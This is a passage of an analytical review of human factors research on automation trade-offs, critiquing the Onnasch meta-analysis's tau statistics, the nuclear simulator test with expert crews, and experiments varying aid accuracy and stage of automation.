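| Diagnosis only, and automatic execution | Worse after automatic execution | Discordant |
| Diagnosis with recommended actions, and automatic execution | Worse after automatic execution | Discordant |

Of the three pairs, none are concordant and two are discordant. All three differ in degree of automation and two differ in performance, so tau is (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2), or −.82. This matches the value in the meta-analysis.

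Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each measure and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they had predicted. They weighted every study equally, regardless of how many people took part.

### The pooled results

| Measure | Studies | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
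| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .05 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .11 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | +.29 | .04 |

The negative tau for workload means that people found the work less demanding with more automation, which is a benefit. Its published p-value is .056, but the published *t* statistic of −1.284, from 12 studies, gives about .11. Of the 12 studies, six found lower workload with more automation, four found no difference, and two found higher workload.

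The other p-values depend on using a one-tailed test, which leaves out the possibility that more automation makes it easier to take over. A two-tailed test would give about .06 for return-to-manual performance and .10 for situation awareness. A one-tailed test is defensible because Onnasch and colleagues had a clear prediction, but some of the experiments they pooled had found the opposite, so a benefit was a real possibility.

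In a set of conditions with no ties, a tau of −.34 would mean that people did worse in the more automated condition in about 67 percent of pairs and better in 33 percent. It does not mean that performance was 34 percent worse.

The strong result for routine performance partly reflects the benefit of having any aid, because unaided work counted as the lowest degree of automation. In the life-support experiment, the unaided group did worst, the group with automatic execution did best, and the other two tied. Five of the six pairs of groups are therefore concordant, which gives the published tau of +.91. Without the unaided group, tau would be +.82. Return-to-manual taus like the one worked out above compare only people who had used some automation, so the routine and return-to-manual results do not always cover the same range of automation.

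Onnasch and colleagues also point out that tau was nearly always higher for routine performance than for return-to-manual performance within the same study. This is true of seven of the eight studies with both values, and the eighth had zero for both. But this pattern can appear even when more automation doesn't harm return-to-manual performance. In one study by Lorenz and colleagues, tau was +.82 for routine performance and +.33 after the automation stopped, so more automation went with better performance both times. That study still counts as evidence for the trade-off if only the difference between the two taus is considered.

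### What the failure measure contains

The meta-analysis's main result, a tau of −.34, covers only return-to-manual performance after a complete breakdown, when there was no wrong output to follow. The method section sets this limit, but the abstract's phrase "when the automation fails" could also include a pilot who obeys a wrong recommendation. The tau is therefore neither a rate of omission or commission errors nor an average of results about them.

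Onnasch and colleagues counted those errors under situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Some of the pooled studies measured it directly, for example by stopping the simulation and asking participants about its current state, and others used questionnaires. Onnasch and colleagues also accepted indirect signs, including omission errors, commission errors and confusion about the automation's mode. They reasoned that people who make these errors have not realised that the automation is wrong.

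Errors and a lack of awareness often occur together, but either can occur without the other. People sometimes follow a directive despite seeing contrary evidence, as Skitka noted. Someone can also have a poor picture of the situation and still reject wrong advice out of general caution. An average that combines quiz answers with errors therefore cannot give the probability of either.

The combined measure can be misleading, as the life-support experiment shows. Its tau of −.71 is a strong negative correlation between degree of automation and situation awareness, even though commission errors did not differ significantly among the three aids and only the unaided group did much better. If the unaided group ranks first and the three aided groups tie, three pairs are discordant and three are tied in performance, so tau is −3 / √(6 × 3), or −.71. The published table doesn't give the ranks, but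 the value was probably calculated this way. If so, it shows that having an aid led to errors, not that having a more automated aid led to more of them.

The meta-analysis's failure results omit some of the best evidence on wrong recommendations. Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues all found that wrong output did more harm when the aid recommended a decision. The meta-analysis includes all three studies, but none has a value for return-to-manual performance or situation awareness. Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment contributes only a tau of +1 for routine performance.

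The robotic-arm experiment by Li and colleagues has no return-to-manual value either, so the severe impairment they reported when the automation failed is not part of the −.34. The experiment contributed a tau of +1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and situation awareness, the most extreme values possible.

Some studies in the pool directly compared errors after wrong output, but Onnasch and colleagues did not average them separately. Three found more harm from wrong recommendations, while the life-support experiment and the Berlin experiment with sleep-deprived students found no detectable difference in commission errors. A count of three to two across such different tasks would be a poor estimate of the effect, but it is more relevant to the question about following bad advice than the return-to-manual average is.

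### The boundary between analysis and action selection

Onnasch and colleagues' most influential suggestion for designers is that the trade-off gets much stronger when automation goes beyond analysing information and starts selecting actions. For the six studies that varied automation across this boundary, they report an average tau of +.68 for routine performance, compared with +.51 for the full set of studies, and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with −.34.

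The second comparison is based on far fewer studies than it seems to be. Five of the six studies have already been mentioned, and the sixth is an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell (2007) in which people supervised several drones. The table shows which measures each study supplied.

| Study | Routine | Return-to-manual | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | +.71 | none | none |
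| Sarter and Schroeder | +1 | none | none |
| Rovira and colleagues | +.84 | none | none |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | none | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues | +.91 | −.82 | −.71 |
| Berlin sleep experiment | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Only the two Berlin experiments supplied return-to-manual data. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* reprints the rows for Sarter and Schroeder and for Cummings and Mitchell with the same return-to-manual cells empty. The mean of the two Berlin values, −.816 and −1, is −.908, which is evidently the source of the −.90. The six routine values average +.74, not the published +.68, but this hardly changes the conclusion about routine work.

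The situation awareness results do not support the boundary. Three of the six studies measured situation awareness, and their average tau is −.24, slightly weaker than the −.29 for all 11 studies.

Even the two Berlin experiments do not show that the harm begins at action selection. In the life-support experiment, that boundary separates the group given a diagnosis from the group given recommended actions, and both groups improved at manual control. Manzey and colleagues combined them because neither received help with carrying out actions. The sleep experiment had no group with recommended actions alone, so its result could come from automating either the choice of actions or their execution.

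On this evidence, the boundary more likely lies between recommending an action and carrying it out. That would also fit the ordinary idea that people tend to stay good at what they keep practicing.

Onnasch and colleagues prefer a different explanation based on the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves. They argue that choosing an action keeps a person aware of the situation, which helps when the automation breaks down. The idea is plausible. A good test would have people carry out actions that an aid had chosen, then remove the aid and measure both their awareness and their manual skill. The group in Berlin that received recommended actions comes close to this. Those participants had less choosing to do, but they still coped well afterwards and didn't show the predicted loss.

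The boundary also emerged from a search for factors that might explain differences between studies. Onnasch and colleagues looked at practice time, participants' expertise, the number of simultaneous tasks, and display quality, but found no clear effect of any of them. When researchers examine several factors in so few studies, one can easily stand out by chance. The comparison has only two return-to-manual values on one side, too few to test properly whether the boundary arose this way.

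Their practical advice is more cautious than one might expect from the −.90. Where taking over by hand is a serious concern, they recommend keeping people at least partly involved in choosing actions and carrying them out. The Berlin results give stronger support for involving people in carrying out actions than for involving them in choosing actions.

### How much depends on two experiments

The nine return-to-manual taus are −1, −.84, −.82, −.41, −.33, 0, 0, +.03 and +.33. Five are clearly negative, which is some support for the lumberjack effect, but two of the three strongest come from the Berlin experiments. Without those two, the remaining seven average −.17, and the same one-tailed test gives a p-value of about .14.

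The Berlin results may still be right. Removing the strongest results from any small set will weaken the average, and the remaining studies still lean in the predicted direction. But the two Berlin experiments used the same simulator, similar participants and much the same procedure, so they are less informative than two experiments on unrelated tasks. The *t* test also treats all nine values as independent, although four of the other seven come from studies by Endsley, Kaber and their co-authors, and two more from Lorenz and colleagues.

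Both Berlin values also rest on fairly weak evidence. Manzey and colleagues call the return-to-manual effect in the life-support experiment "weak". It appeared for control of the oxygen level (p < .05) but not for the accuracy of diagnosis, and diagnosis times improved across the groups. A ranking that combines several measures may not reflect this weakness. If three groups tie on two measures and one group is worse on the third, that group still comes last in the combined ranking, and tau is −.82.

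In the sleep experiment, the disadvantage of automatic execution appeared mainly at night. The evidence was an interaction between time of day, block and type of aid (p = .05 for diagnosis time and just under .09 for oxygen control). The resulting tau of −1 does not show that the effect was borderline or that it mainly concerned tired people.

The value of −1 was also the only negative value the experiment could have produced, because two aids give only one pair to compare and tau must then be −1, 0 or +1. A study with three or four aids can produce intermediate values. Small studies with two conditions can therefore shift the average further in either direction than larger studies with a more detailed design.

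### What ranks cannot show

Onnasch and colleagues used ranks because the original publications rarely reported effect sizes, so a conventional meta-analysis would have had to leave out many of the 18 studies. They could have estimated effect sizes from the *F* statistics, but an *F* statistic for several conditions shows only that some of them differ, not whether performance rises or falls with automation. They also followed earlier work that had pooled results by significance, including that of Wickens and Dixon. Their worry about losing studies was realistic, since Rein and colleagues could keep only nine of the original studies when they re-analysed Wickens and Dixon's data with effect sizes.

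Ranks, however, discard the size of every difference. Suppose one experiment finds that commission errors rise from 5 to 8 percent when a more automated aid replaces a simpler one, and another finds a rise from 5 to 60 percent. If both differences are statistically significant, both experiments get a tau of −1 for performance. Nobody can calculate the probability that an operator will make an error from an average of such values.

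Small experiments have the opposite problem, because the meta-analysis counts a real difference as a tie if it isn't statistically significant. For example, it treats the 43 and 50 percent commission error rates in the life-support experiment as equal. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led them to underestimate some effects. The meta-analysis could therefore overstate the harm from automation, because it relies on a few borderline results, or understate it, because its other studies were too small to detect harm.

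Ranks also don't show the shape of the relation between automation and performance. Onnasch and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which performance after a failure stays constant up to a high degree of automation and only then drops. Designers could then automate up to that point and get most of the routine benefit without worsening performance after a failure. To find that point, researchers would need to know the size of each step in both automation and performance.

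The same tau can even describe opposite patterns. Take three aids with no ties in performance:

| Performance after the aid stops | Low automation | Medium automation | High automation | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium automation is best | Second | First | Third | −.33 |
| Medium automation is worst | First | Third | Second | −.33 |

Endsley and Kiris suggested in 1995 that medium levels of automation are the best compromise because they keep people involved while reducing their work. Onnasch and colleagues doubt this and conclude that each increase in automation seems to raise the risk of trouble when people return to manual work. An average tau of −.34 indicates that manual performance after that return tends to fall as automation increases over the whole range. But a steady decline, a sudden drop or a dip in the middle could all produce that average, so it cannot establish that each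 increase adds risk.

### The 2010 precursor and later pooled studies

Wickens, Li, Santamaria, Sebok and Sarter used the term "degree of automation" before this meta-analysis, in a short 2010 conference paper, *Stages and levels of automation*. The 2010 definition, as Manzey and colleagues quote it, already covered both levels and stages, and the 2014 meta-analysis turned it into explicit rules for ranking. The two papers share a subject and two authors, so they may well draw on some of the same experiments, and counting them as independent confirmations of the lumberjack effect would be a mistake.

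*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) pools driving studies that examined some of the same outcomes. It compares two degrees of automation: adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead, and highly automated driving, which takes over much more of the driving. When drivers did other things at the same time, their situation awareness was worse with either system than in manual driving. The review also found that a driver with adaptive cruise control still has to watch the road, whereas a driver in a highly automated car can turn to something else.

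This suggests that the harm from more automation depends partly on what people do with the attention it frees. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of that behaviour, including where drivers look and how much they engage in other activities. These outcomes bear on whether a driver will notice a failure, but they don't measure how often drivers miss one. A driver who glances away for two seconds may miss a hazard that the car has also missed, or may look back in time to brake.

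## Whether the trade-off holds for expert operators

Most of the evidence for the lumberjack effect comes from students who learned a laboratory task in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies that Onnasch and colleagues pooled tested anyone else. Nuclear plant operators have years of experience, work in crews and follow written procedures. They might catch failures that students would miss, or might depend on automation in ways that a short session can't reproduce.

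*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the best-known test with experts, which found no sign that more automation made licensed crews worse at handling a failure. This is a good reason not to assume that laboratory effects carry over to a control room. But the experiment can't show that experts are protected from the effect, because it was small and the aid never gave wrong advice.

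### The nuclear simulator experiment

The experiment took place in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the working of a whole plant. Eight crews of three licensed operators used a computerised procedure system, which helps operators work through a written procedure. Every crew worked at four degrees of automation, one manual and three increasingly automated. Each degree came with a different variant of the scenario, assigned at random.

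All the variants had the same three phases:

1. For about 30 minutes, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed, which left a relief valve stuck open. The automation then could not continue, because the conditions for its next step were not met.
2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, such as a leak in the turbine hall, brought the relief system into operation. The crew had to close a separate block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
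3. The reactor shut down automatically and the relief system operated again, so the crew had to close the block valve once more.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give statistics for what is evidently the same experiment, run in 2002.

| Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Response time | None detected |
| Task performance | None detected |
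| Workload | None detected |
| Situation awareness | Better |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of difficulty in carrying out the procedure | Worse |

The lumberjack effect predicts that a higher degree of automation will lead to slower or poorer responses to failure, lower workload and worse situation awareness. Neither the objective measures nor the workload ratings showed these effects, and situation awareness was better with more automation. Only the operators' opinions of how the work had gone matched the prediction.

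### Why laboratory results might not carry over

In a laboratory, an experimenter can automate one more step of a task without changing anything else. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that automation and taskwork are too entangled in a real plant for this separation to mean much. They also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot predict how people will perform in them by extrapolating from simple tasks. They prefer to build knowledge from realistic simulators, one setting at a time.

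They support this argument with the four pooled studies that tested people other than students. In three of them, more automation had no detectable effect on situation awareness. Only one of the three measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no detectable effect on that either. The three studies are limited tests of expertise. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) had six participants, military personnel whose expertise was in other areas. Cummings and Mitchell also recruited military personnel, but they had three people in each condition and used a futuristic task that only partly matched the participants' experience. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested 20 air traffic controllers, who tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (p = .14).

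The fourth study, Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment with professional pilots, supports the opposite conclusion, because wrong information did more harm when it came as a recommendation. Jamieson and Skraaning took their figures from the meta-analysis, so their table lists only the experiment's benefit for routine performance and omits the most relevant finding about experts who receive wrong advice. That finding is also fragile, but it is at least as relevant to commission errors as the nuclear result.

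Jamieson and Skraaning also describe an earlier procedure experiment in another simulator. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, and the degree of automation had no detectable effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. Judging by the statistical test, there were only six participants. They worked alone and didn't have to use the procedure system. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, although a summary table in the same slides lists them as licensed.

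In a third study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers screened the recordings for signs that operators had fallen "out of the loop", meaning they had lost touch with what the automation was doing. They found 17 probable episodes, had process experts examine them, and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But the study did not vary the degree of automation, so it can't show whether the same operators would have done better with less automation.

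### Failures of the plant and failures of the aid

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The first is that a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system worked as intended. They argue that in a proper test, the procedure system would have become unavailable, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical state of the relief system. If an aid keeps working while something else breaks, more automation might well help people manage the fault.

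Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusions. They returned to the definition of failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues from three aviation events that the usual definition is too narrow. The article proposes a taxonomy with three kinds of automation failure:

- **Elementary failures** are faults in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
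- **Systemic failures** arise from the automation's connections with other equipment. Before the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, for example, a sensor fed wrong information to automated cockpit systems.
- **Human-automation interaction breakdowns** come from a poor match between the design and its users, such as a mode of operation that the display doesn't reveal.

The taxonomy lists human and organisational slips separately. Under its broader definition, the stuck valve is a legitimate test because it stopped the automated procedure. An operator who has lost an automated function may not care which component failed. One commentator accepted the other four objections but rejected the one about the valve, because the failure resembled many that happen in practice.

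The valve failure was realistic, but it doesn't test how people respond to wrong advice, because the aid gave the crew no wrong report to follow. The procedure could not continue, and the interruption itself was a sign that something was wrong. A commission error would have been possible if the system had instead reported the relief valve closed and moved on to the next step. The crew would also have had less reason to look for the fault.

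For the same reason, the taxonomy can't predict error rates on its own. A faulty sensor might cause a false alarm, a missed problem or a wrong recommendation, all of which count as systemic failures. Commentators pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to each category. The researchers who proposed the taxonomy accept this, and have begun simulator studies of how operators respond to systemic failures. The taxonomy is more useful for choosing what to test. It discourages experimenters from always using a sudden, unexplained loss of the aid, which may be easy to program but is only one way automation fails.

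### What the measures captured

The objection about situation awareness is strong. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers scored the ratings on their agreement with plant experts' judgments. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The ratings may also reflect general knowledge of the plant. Because operators gave them at the end, they may not show what the operators understood when the valve first stuck.

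The researchers defended the questionnaire by arguing that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for process control, and that stopping a realistic scenario to ask questions disrupts the work. They had based the questionnaire on an eye-tracking measure that correlated moderately (about .5 in size) with an established test. Those correlations are evidence for the eye-tracking measure, which recorded where operators looked during the scenario, but they don't validate a questionnaire given afterwards.

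The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers report that automation accounted for 30 percent of the variation in the scores, but that figure comes from a test for a steady upward trend. The overall comparison of the four conditions was borderline (p = .05), and its published *F* statistic implies that automation accounted for about 11 percent. Its degrees of freedom suggest that the analysis counted 22 individual operators rather than eight crews. Operators in the same crew shared every scenario, so their answers were probably not independent, and the trend may be less certain than its p-value of .01 suggests.

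Jamieson and Skraaning can fairly reply that the meta-analysis itself accepted many indirect measures of situation awareness, including errors. Its supporters therefore can't easily dismiss an indirect measure only when the result goes against them.

Wickens and colleagues also object that the study gave too little weight to the operators' opinions. The degree of automation had large effects on these opinions, accounting for about 41 percent of the variation in ratings of cooperation and 20 percent in ratings of difficulty with the procedure. The study's researchers reply that the lumberjack model makes no prediction about such opinions, and that operators may have disliked the automation because it was unfamiliar. Experienced operators may also notice a risk before it shows up in performance, which would make their discomfort a useful warning. But the ratings don't measure error, and the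 operators who gave them did not perform detectably worse.

The last objection about measures is that the study did not record routine performance, so it couldn't test the whole trade-off. This matters less for error after a failure, because if more automation makes people worse at handling failures, comparing failure performance alone can reveal it. But routine data would have helped check whether the added automation changed how the crews worked. If it barely did, there would be little reason to expect it to change their response to a stuck valve.

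### How much eight crews can show

The remaining objection is that finding no significant difference is weak evidence of no difference unless the experiment had a good chance of detecting one.

With eight crews, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a large difference between two degrees of automation. Suppose each crew's score at one degree is subtracted from its score at the other, and *s* is the standard deviation of those eight differences. By a rough calculation, the true average difference would have to be nearly 1.2 × *s* to give an 80 percent chance of a significant result. If it were half of *s*, which could still matter in a nuclear plant, the chance would be less than one in four.

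Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that statistical power may have been rather weak for response time and task performance. They then added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect (p = .78 for response time and p = .70 for task performance). They put the power of this larger analysis at 94 percent. This is their best answer to the objection, and it makes a large effect in these scenarios less likely. But power is calculated for an effect of an assumed size, so an analysis with 94 percent power to detect one effect can still miss a smaller one. If the new data came from the same crews, they also added information about those crews without increasing the number of crews studied.

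One of the fifteen commentaries on the taxonomy article recommended Bayesian statistics for this problem. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A factor of 10 in favour of no effect, for example, means the data were ten times as probable if automation had no effect as if it had one. The commentary treats a factor above 3 as weak evidence and above 10 as strong. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can distinguish evidence for no effect from a lack of evidence either way.

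A Bayes factor can't make up for a small sample, however. To calculate one, an analyst has to say in advance how large an effect would be if there were one. Suppose that eight crews performed exactly equally, on average, at two degrees of automation. On the common assumption that an effect is as likely to be below 0.7 × *s* as above, the Bayes factor for no effect would be only about 3, which barely counts as weak evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning worry that such assumptions are subjective, and the example partly supports them. If the analyst puts the midpoint at 1 × *s* instead, the same data give a factor of about 4.

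Another difficulty is that each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so the later ones can't have been much of a surprise. The researchers point out that crews did not simply learn the solution, since some never found it and others applied it late or inconsistently. They also randomised the order of the conditions, which protects against a systematic bias but does not make the later failures unexpected. With eight crews and four conditions, an average of only two crews met their first stuck valve at any one degree of automation. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about the first failure after a long run of success, when laboratory studies suggest people are most vulnerable.

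Studies in realistic simulators may never observe enough first failures to settle the question separately for each kind of plant. If each crew met one failure and counted as one case, it would take about 190 crews, split between two groups, to reliably detect a rise in the error rate from 40 to 60 percent, by the same calculation as for the Berlin life-support experiment.

The two sides also disagree about which claim a null result would have to refute. Jamieson and Skraaning treat the lumberjack effect as a universal prediction, and its supporters have sometimes worded it that way. Wickens states in *The lumberjack analogy of automation dependence* that the higher the degree of automation, the "more catastrophic the human response when automation fails", and makes no exception for experts. Defenders reply that the effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that don't find it prove little.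 That is a reasonable defence of an average tendency, but it doesn't give a designer grounds to expect the effect in a particular control room. The designer would also have little use for a claim that no realistic null result could count against.

Defenders of the trade-off also cite accidents involving experienced crews. These accidents show that experts can lose track of what automation is doing, but not how often experts catch its failures, because a failure that a crew handles well rarely leads to an accident report. They also can't show whether the same crew would have done better with a less automated aid.

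### Testing novices and experts on the same tasks

The operators in the nuclear experiment had more training than the students in the laboratory studies, but they also had different tasks, different failures and colleagues to help them, so expertise alone may not explain any difference in results. A clearer test would give novices and experts the same aid and the same failures.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has tried something similar for common control-room tasks. Its researchers ran three large experiments with novices, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator to check the findings. A similar programme could vary the degree of automation and have the aid give wrong advice once. If novices and former operators responded similarly, researchers could use larger groups of novices to estimate error rates that would take too many crews to measure directly.

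More recent work on automated procedures has examined other outcomes. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) had each participant carry out an emergency procedure at two levels of automation, and focused on workload and trust. Trust may affect how often operators check an aid, but a trust rating doesn't measure the share of the aid's failures that they miss.

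### Levels of automation as a guide to design

Given this history, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that designers should use levels of automation to predict human performance at all. Kaber, whose 2018 paper they were answering, admits that the predictions have been inconsistent but would refine the levels rather than abandon them, partly because designers find them handy and have no good replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of an alternative is no reason to keep using a model that predicts poorly, especially where safety is at stake.

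Jamieson and Skraaning argue, in part, that real systems are hard to rank by degree of automation. Plant experts had classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation for a 1998 experiment. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm those classifications from records of how often and how long the plant's automatic devices had acted, and how often operators had stepped in for them. The answer changed with how they combined the figures, and they could justify almost any classification.

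A 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Jamieson and Skraaning quote, describes several airlines that had similar trouble with policies based on a fixed hierarchy of automation levels. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions separately and in many combinations, so no single hierarchy fitted. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots choose whichever combination suited the situation.

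These examples are good evidence against assigning a single level of automation to a whole cockpit or control room, but weaker evidence against comparing the levels of two versions of the same aid. A designer can still ask whether a procedure system should display a diagnosis or recommend the next step. The nuclear experiment itself depended on ordering four versions of its procedure system from manual to highly automated.

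Even a clear ordering of degrees of automation leaves out some design choices that could affect error. For example, when designing for highly automated plants, Jamieson and Skraaning faced the question of whether one operator should deal with an automated agent alone or the whole crew should be able to follow the exchange. The degree of automation is the same in both arrangements, but in the second a colleague could notice a wrong recommendation before anyone acts on it.

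## Experiments that vary accuracy and stage together

Knowing how accuracy and the form of support each affect error isn't enough to predict what happens when both change, because the effect of one may depend on the other. Statisticians call this an interaction. For example, if an aid fails often, people may be on guard against everything it tells them, so a wrong recommendation might do little more harm than wrong information. If the aid rarely fails, a wrong recommendation might do much more harm than wrong information.

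The numbers in the following table are invented. Each error rate is the percentage of the aid's wrong outputs that lead to a human error.

| Aid's accuracy | Error rate, wrong information | Error rate, wrong recommendation | Cost of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| 80% | 35% | 65% | 30 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two increases in the error rate, or 20 points. If the effects of accuracy and form had added up, the error rate in the bottom row would have been 45 percent instead of 65. A researcher who averaged the two rows would report that recommendations add 20 points, which is wrong for both aids.

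The more accurate aid also fails half as often. At 60 percent accuracy, the aid fails in 40 of every 100 cases, so the 10-point increase in the error rate adds 4 errors. At 80 percent, it fails in 20 cases, so the 30-point increase adds 6. The more accurate aid's recommendations add more errors in total only because they add more than twice as many per failure. Neither figure counts the errors that recommendations prevent when they are right.

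### Why the cost might depend on accuracy

The simple model of status and command displays can produce an interaction without a new assumption about recommendations. Its conditional error rate is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*), where *p* is the chance of catching a wrong diagnosis in the raw data and *q* is the chance of catching it while choosing a response. Suppose that *q* is 30 percent when the aid gives only information and 5 percent when it gives a recommendation, and that people check the raw data less carefully when the aid is more accurate.

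| Aid | *p* | Error rate, wrong information | Error rate, wrong recommendation | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 60% | 28% | 38% | 10 points | 1.36 |
| More accurate | 30% | 49% | 66.5% | 17.5 points | 1.36 |

The recommendation weakens the second check by the same amount in both rows. This causes a larger increase in uncaught mistakes with the more accurate aid because more mistakes get past the first check.

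Whether accuracy and stage interact also depends on the scale. They interact when the effect is measured in percentage points but not when it is measured as a ratio, because a recommendation multiplies the error rate by 1.36 at both accuracy levels. Percentage points are the better scale for estimating how many extra errors to expect. A researcher who thinks that accuracy makes people defer to recommendations in particular should also look for a ratio that rises with accuracy, since a growing gap in points could come from people checking everything less.

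### Wrong advice in a simulated battle

Few experiments have varied accuracy and stage together. They include Onnasch (2015) and a command-and-control experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), which compared decisions after correct and incorrect advice. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes the task and its results.

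Participants saw a map of a battlefield with enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. They had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to engage it. The experiment compared four aids:

- **Information:** a list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with details such as the distance between them.
- **Low decision automation:** a list of all the pairings in order of priority.
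- **Medium decision automation:** the three best pairings.
- **High decision automation:** the single best pairing.

The aids were correct either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Crocoll and Coury's earlier comparison had used only one level of accuracy.

Correct aids made decisions more accurate. The decision aids helped more than the information aid did. Among the decision aids, the full list helped least, the top three helped more, and the single best choice helped most. Correct decision aids also made participants significantly faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids but not with the information aid.

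Wrong decision advice did more harm when the aid was more reliable. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this harm "particularly prominent" at 80 percent reliability and less so at 60 percent, although their text gives no percentages for its size. They suggest that people come to rely too much on an aid that is rarely wrong, and then follow its wrong advice uncritically. They think an information aid does less harm because it doesn't rate the options or hide the raw data. The user still has to judge each option, and may consider some that a decision aid would have left out.

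They recommend a moderate level of decision automation for high-risk work, so that the operator contributes to the decision. The experiment better supports limiting automation to providing information. Even the least automated decision aid, which ranked every option and left the choice to the participant, drastically reduced accuracy when it was wrong. Replacing a single recommendation with a ranked list would lose some of the benefit of correct advice and might not prevent much of the harm from wrong advice.

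The information aid could also look safer than the decision aid partly because its failures mattered less, even if participants were no better at noticing them. An unranked list can't name the wrong pairing as the best one. It can only fail through what it lists, such as a wrong distance, and that doesn't always change which pairing is best.

The drop in accuracy when an aid is wrong also depends on how well people do when it is right, unlike the conditional error rate, which covers only cases where the aid is wrong. Suppose participants chose correctly 95 percent of the time after right recommendations, 85 percent after right information, and 60 percent after either kind of wrong output. The drop would be 35 points for recommendations and 25 for information, but the conditional error rate would be 40 percent for both. Correct decision aids did help more than correct information in this experiment,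 so some of the larger drop could reflect a higher starting point. The same problem affects the comparison between 80 and 60 percent reliability if participants also made better use of correct advice from the more reliable aid.

Neither of the two aids was very reliable. If failures occur at random, an aid with accuracy *r* is right an average of *r* / (1 − *r*) times before its first failure, which is 1.5 times at 60 percent accuracy, 4 times at 80 percent and 49 times at 98 percent. The experiment compares an aid that people quickly learn to doubt with one that is wrong in one case out of five on average. If the explanation is right, the harm should be greater still at 98 percent, but testing only two levels of accuracy cannot show how it would grow or whether it would level off.

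### Luggage screening

In a luggage-screening task, accuracy mattered more for an aid that gave information than for one that gave a recommendation. In *The Effect of Differing Degrees of Automation and Reliability*, Liechty (2019) showed participants simulated X-ray images of bags for between a quarter of a second and three seconds. They had to stop any bag with a knife in it and pass the others. Each participant worked without an aid, with one that highlighted a suspicious area, and with one that recommended stopping or passing the bag. The aids were 90 percent reliable in one experiment and 60 percent reliable in another, which used different participants.

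At 90 percent accuracy, both aids improved participants' sensitivity (their ability to tell bags with a knife from bags without one), and the location aid improved it more. At 60 percent, neither aid had a detectable effect. In the combined analysis of 46 people, sensitivity was about 1.4 standard deviations lower at 60 percent than at 90 percent with the location aid, and about 1.0 lower with the recommendation. These differences are rough estimates calculated from the analysis's test statistics.

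Liechty interprets this as a failure to find the lumberjack effect, which would predict a bigger loss with the recommendation. But sensitivity covers all the bags, including those on which the aid was right, so it can't show how people responded to the aid's failures. An invented example shows how misleading it could be:

| | Location aid | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions when the aid is right | 90% | 80% |
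| Correct decisions when the aid is wrong | 60% | 60% |
| Overall, 90% reliable aid | 87% | 78% |
| Overall, 60% reliable aid | 78% | 72% |

Overall performance falls by 9 points with the location aid and 6 with the recommendation, although people err on 40 percent of failures with either aid. Performance falls further with the location aid only because that aid helps more when it is right.

The published statistics also do not establish that accuracy affected performance more with one aid than with the other. The strong evidence for an interaction (a Bayes factor of about 48) comes from an analysis that included the unaided condition. Unaided performance could hardly depend on how reliable the aids were, so an interaction would appear even if accuracy affected performance equally with both aids.

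Response times followed a different pattern from sensitivity. People responded faster with the 90 percent reliable recommendation than with the location aid or no aid, but the 60 percent reliable recommendation slowed them down. Perhaps participants accepted the better recommendation quickly and took time to consider the poorer one. That would fit the account by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, although a fast response is not necessarily wrong.

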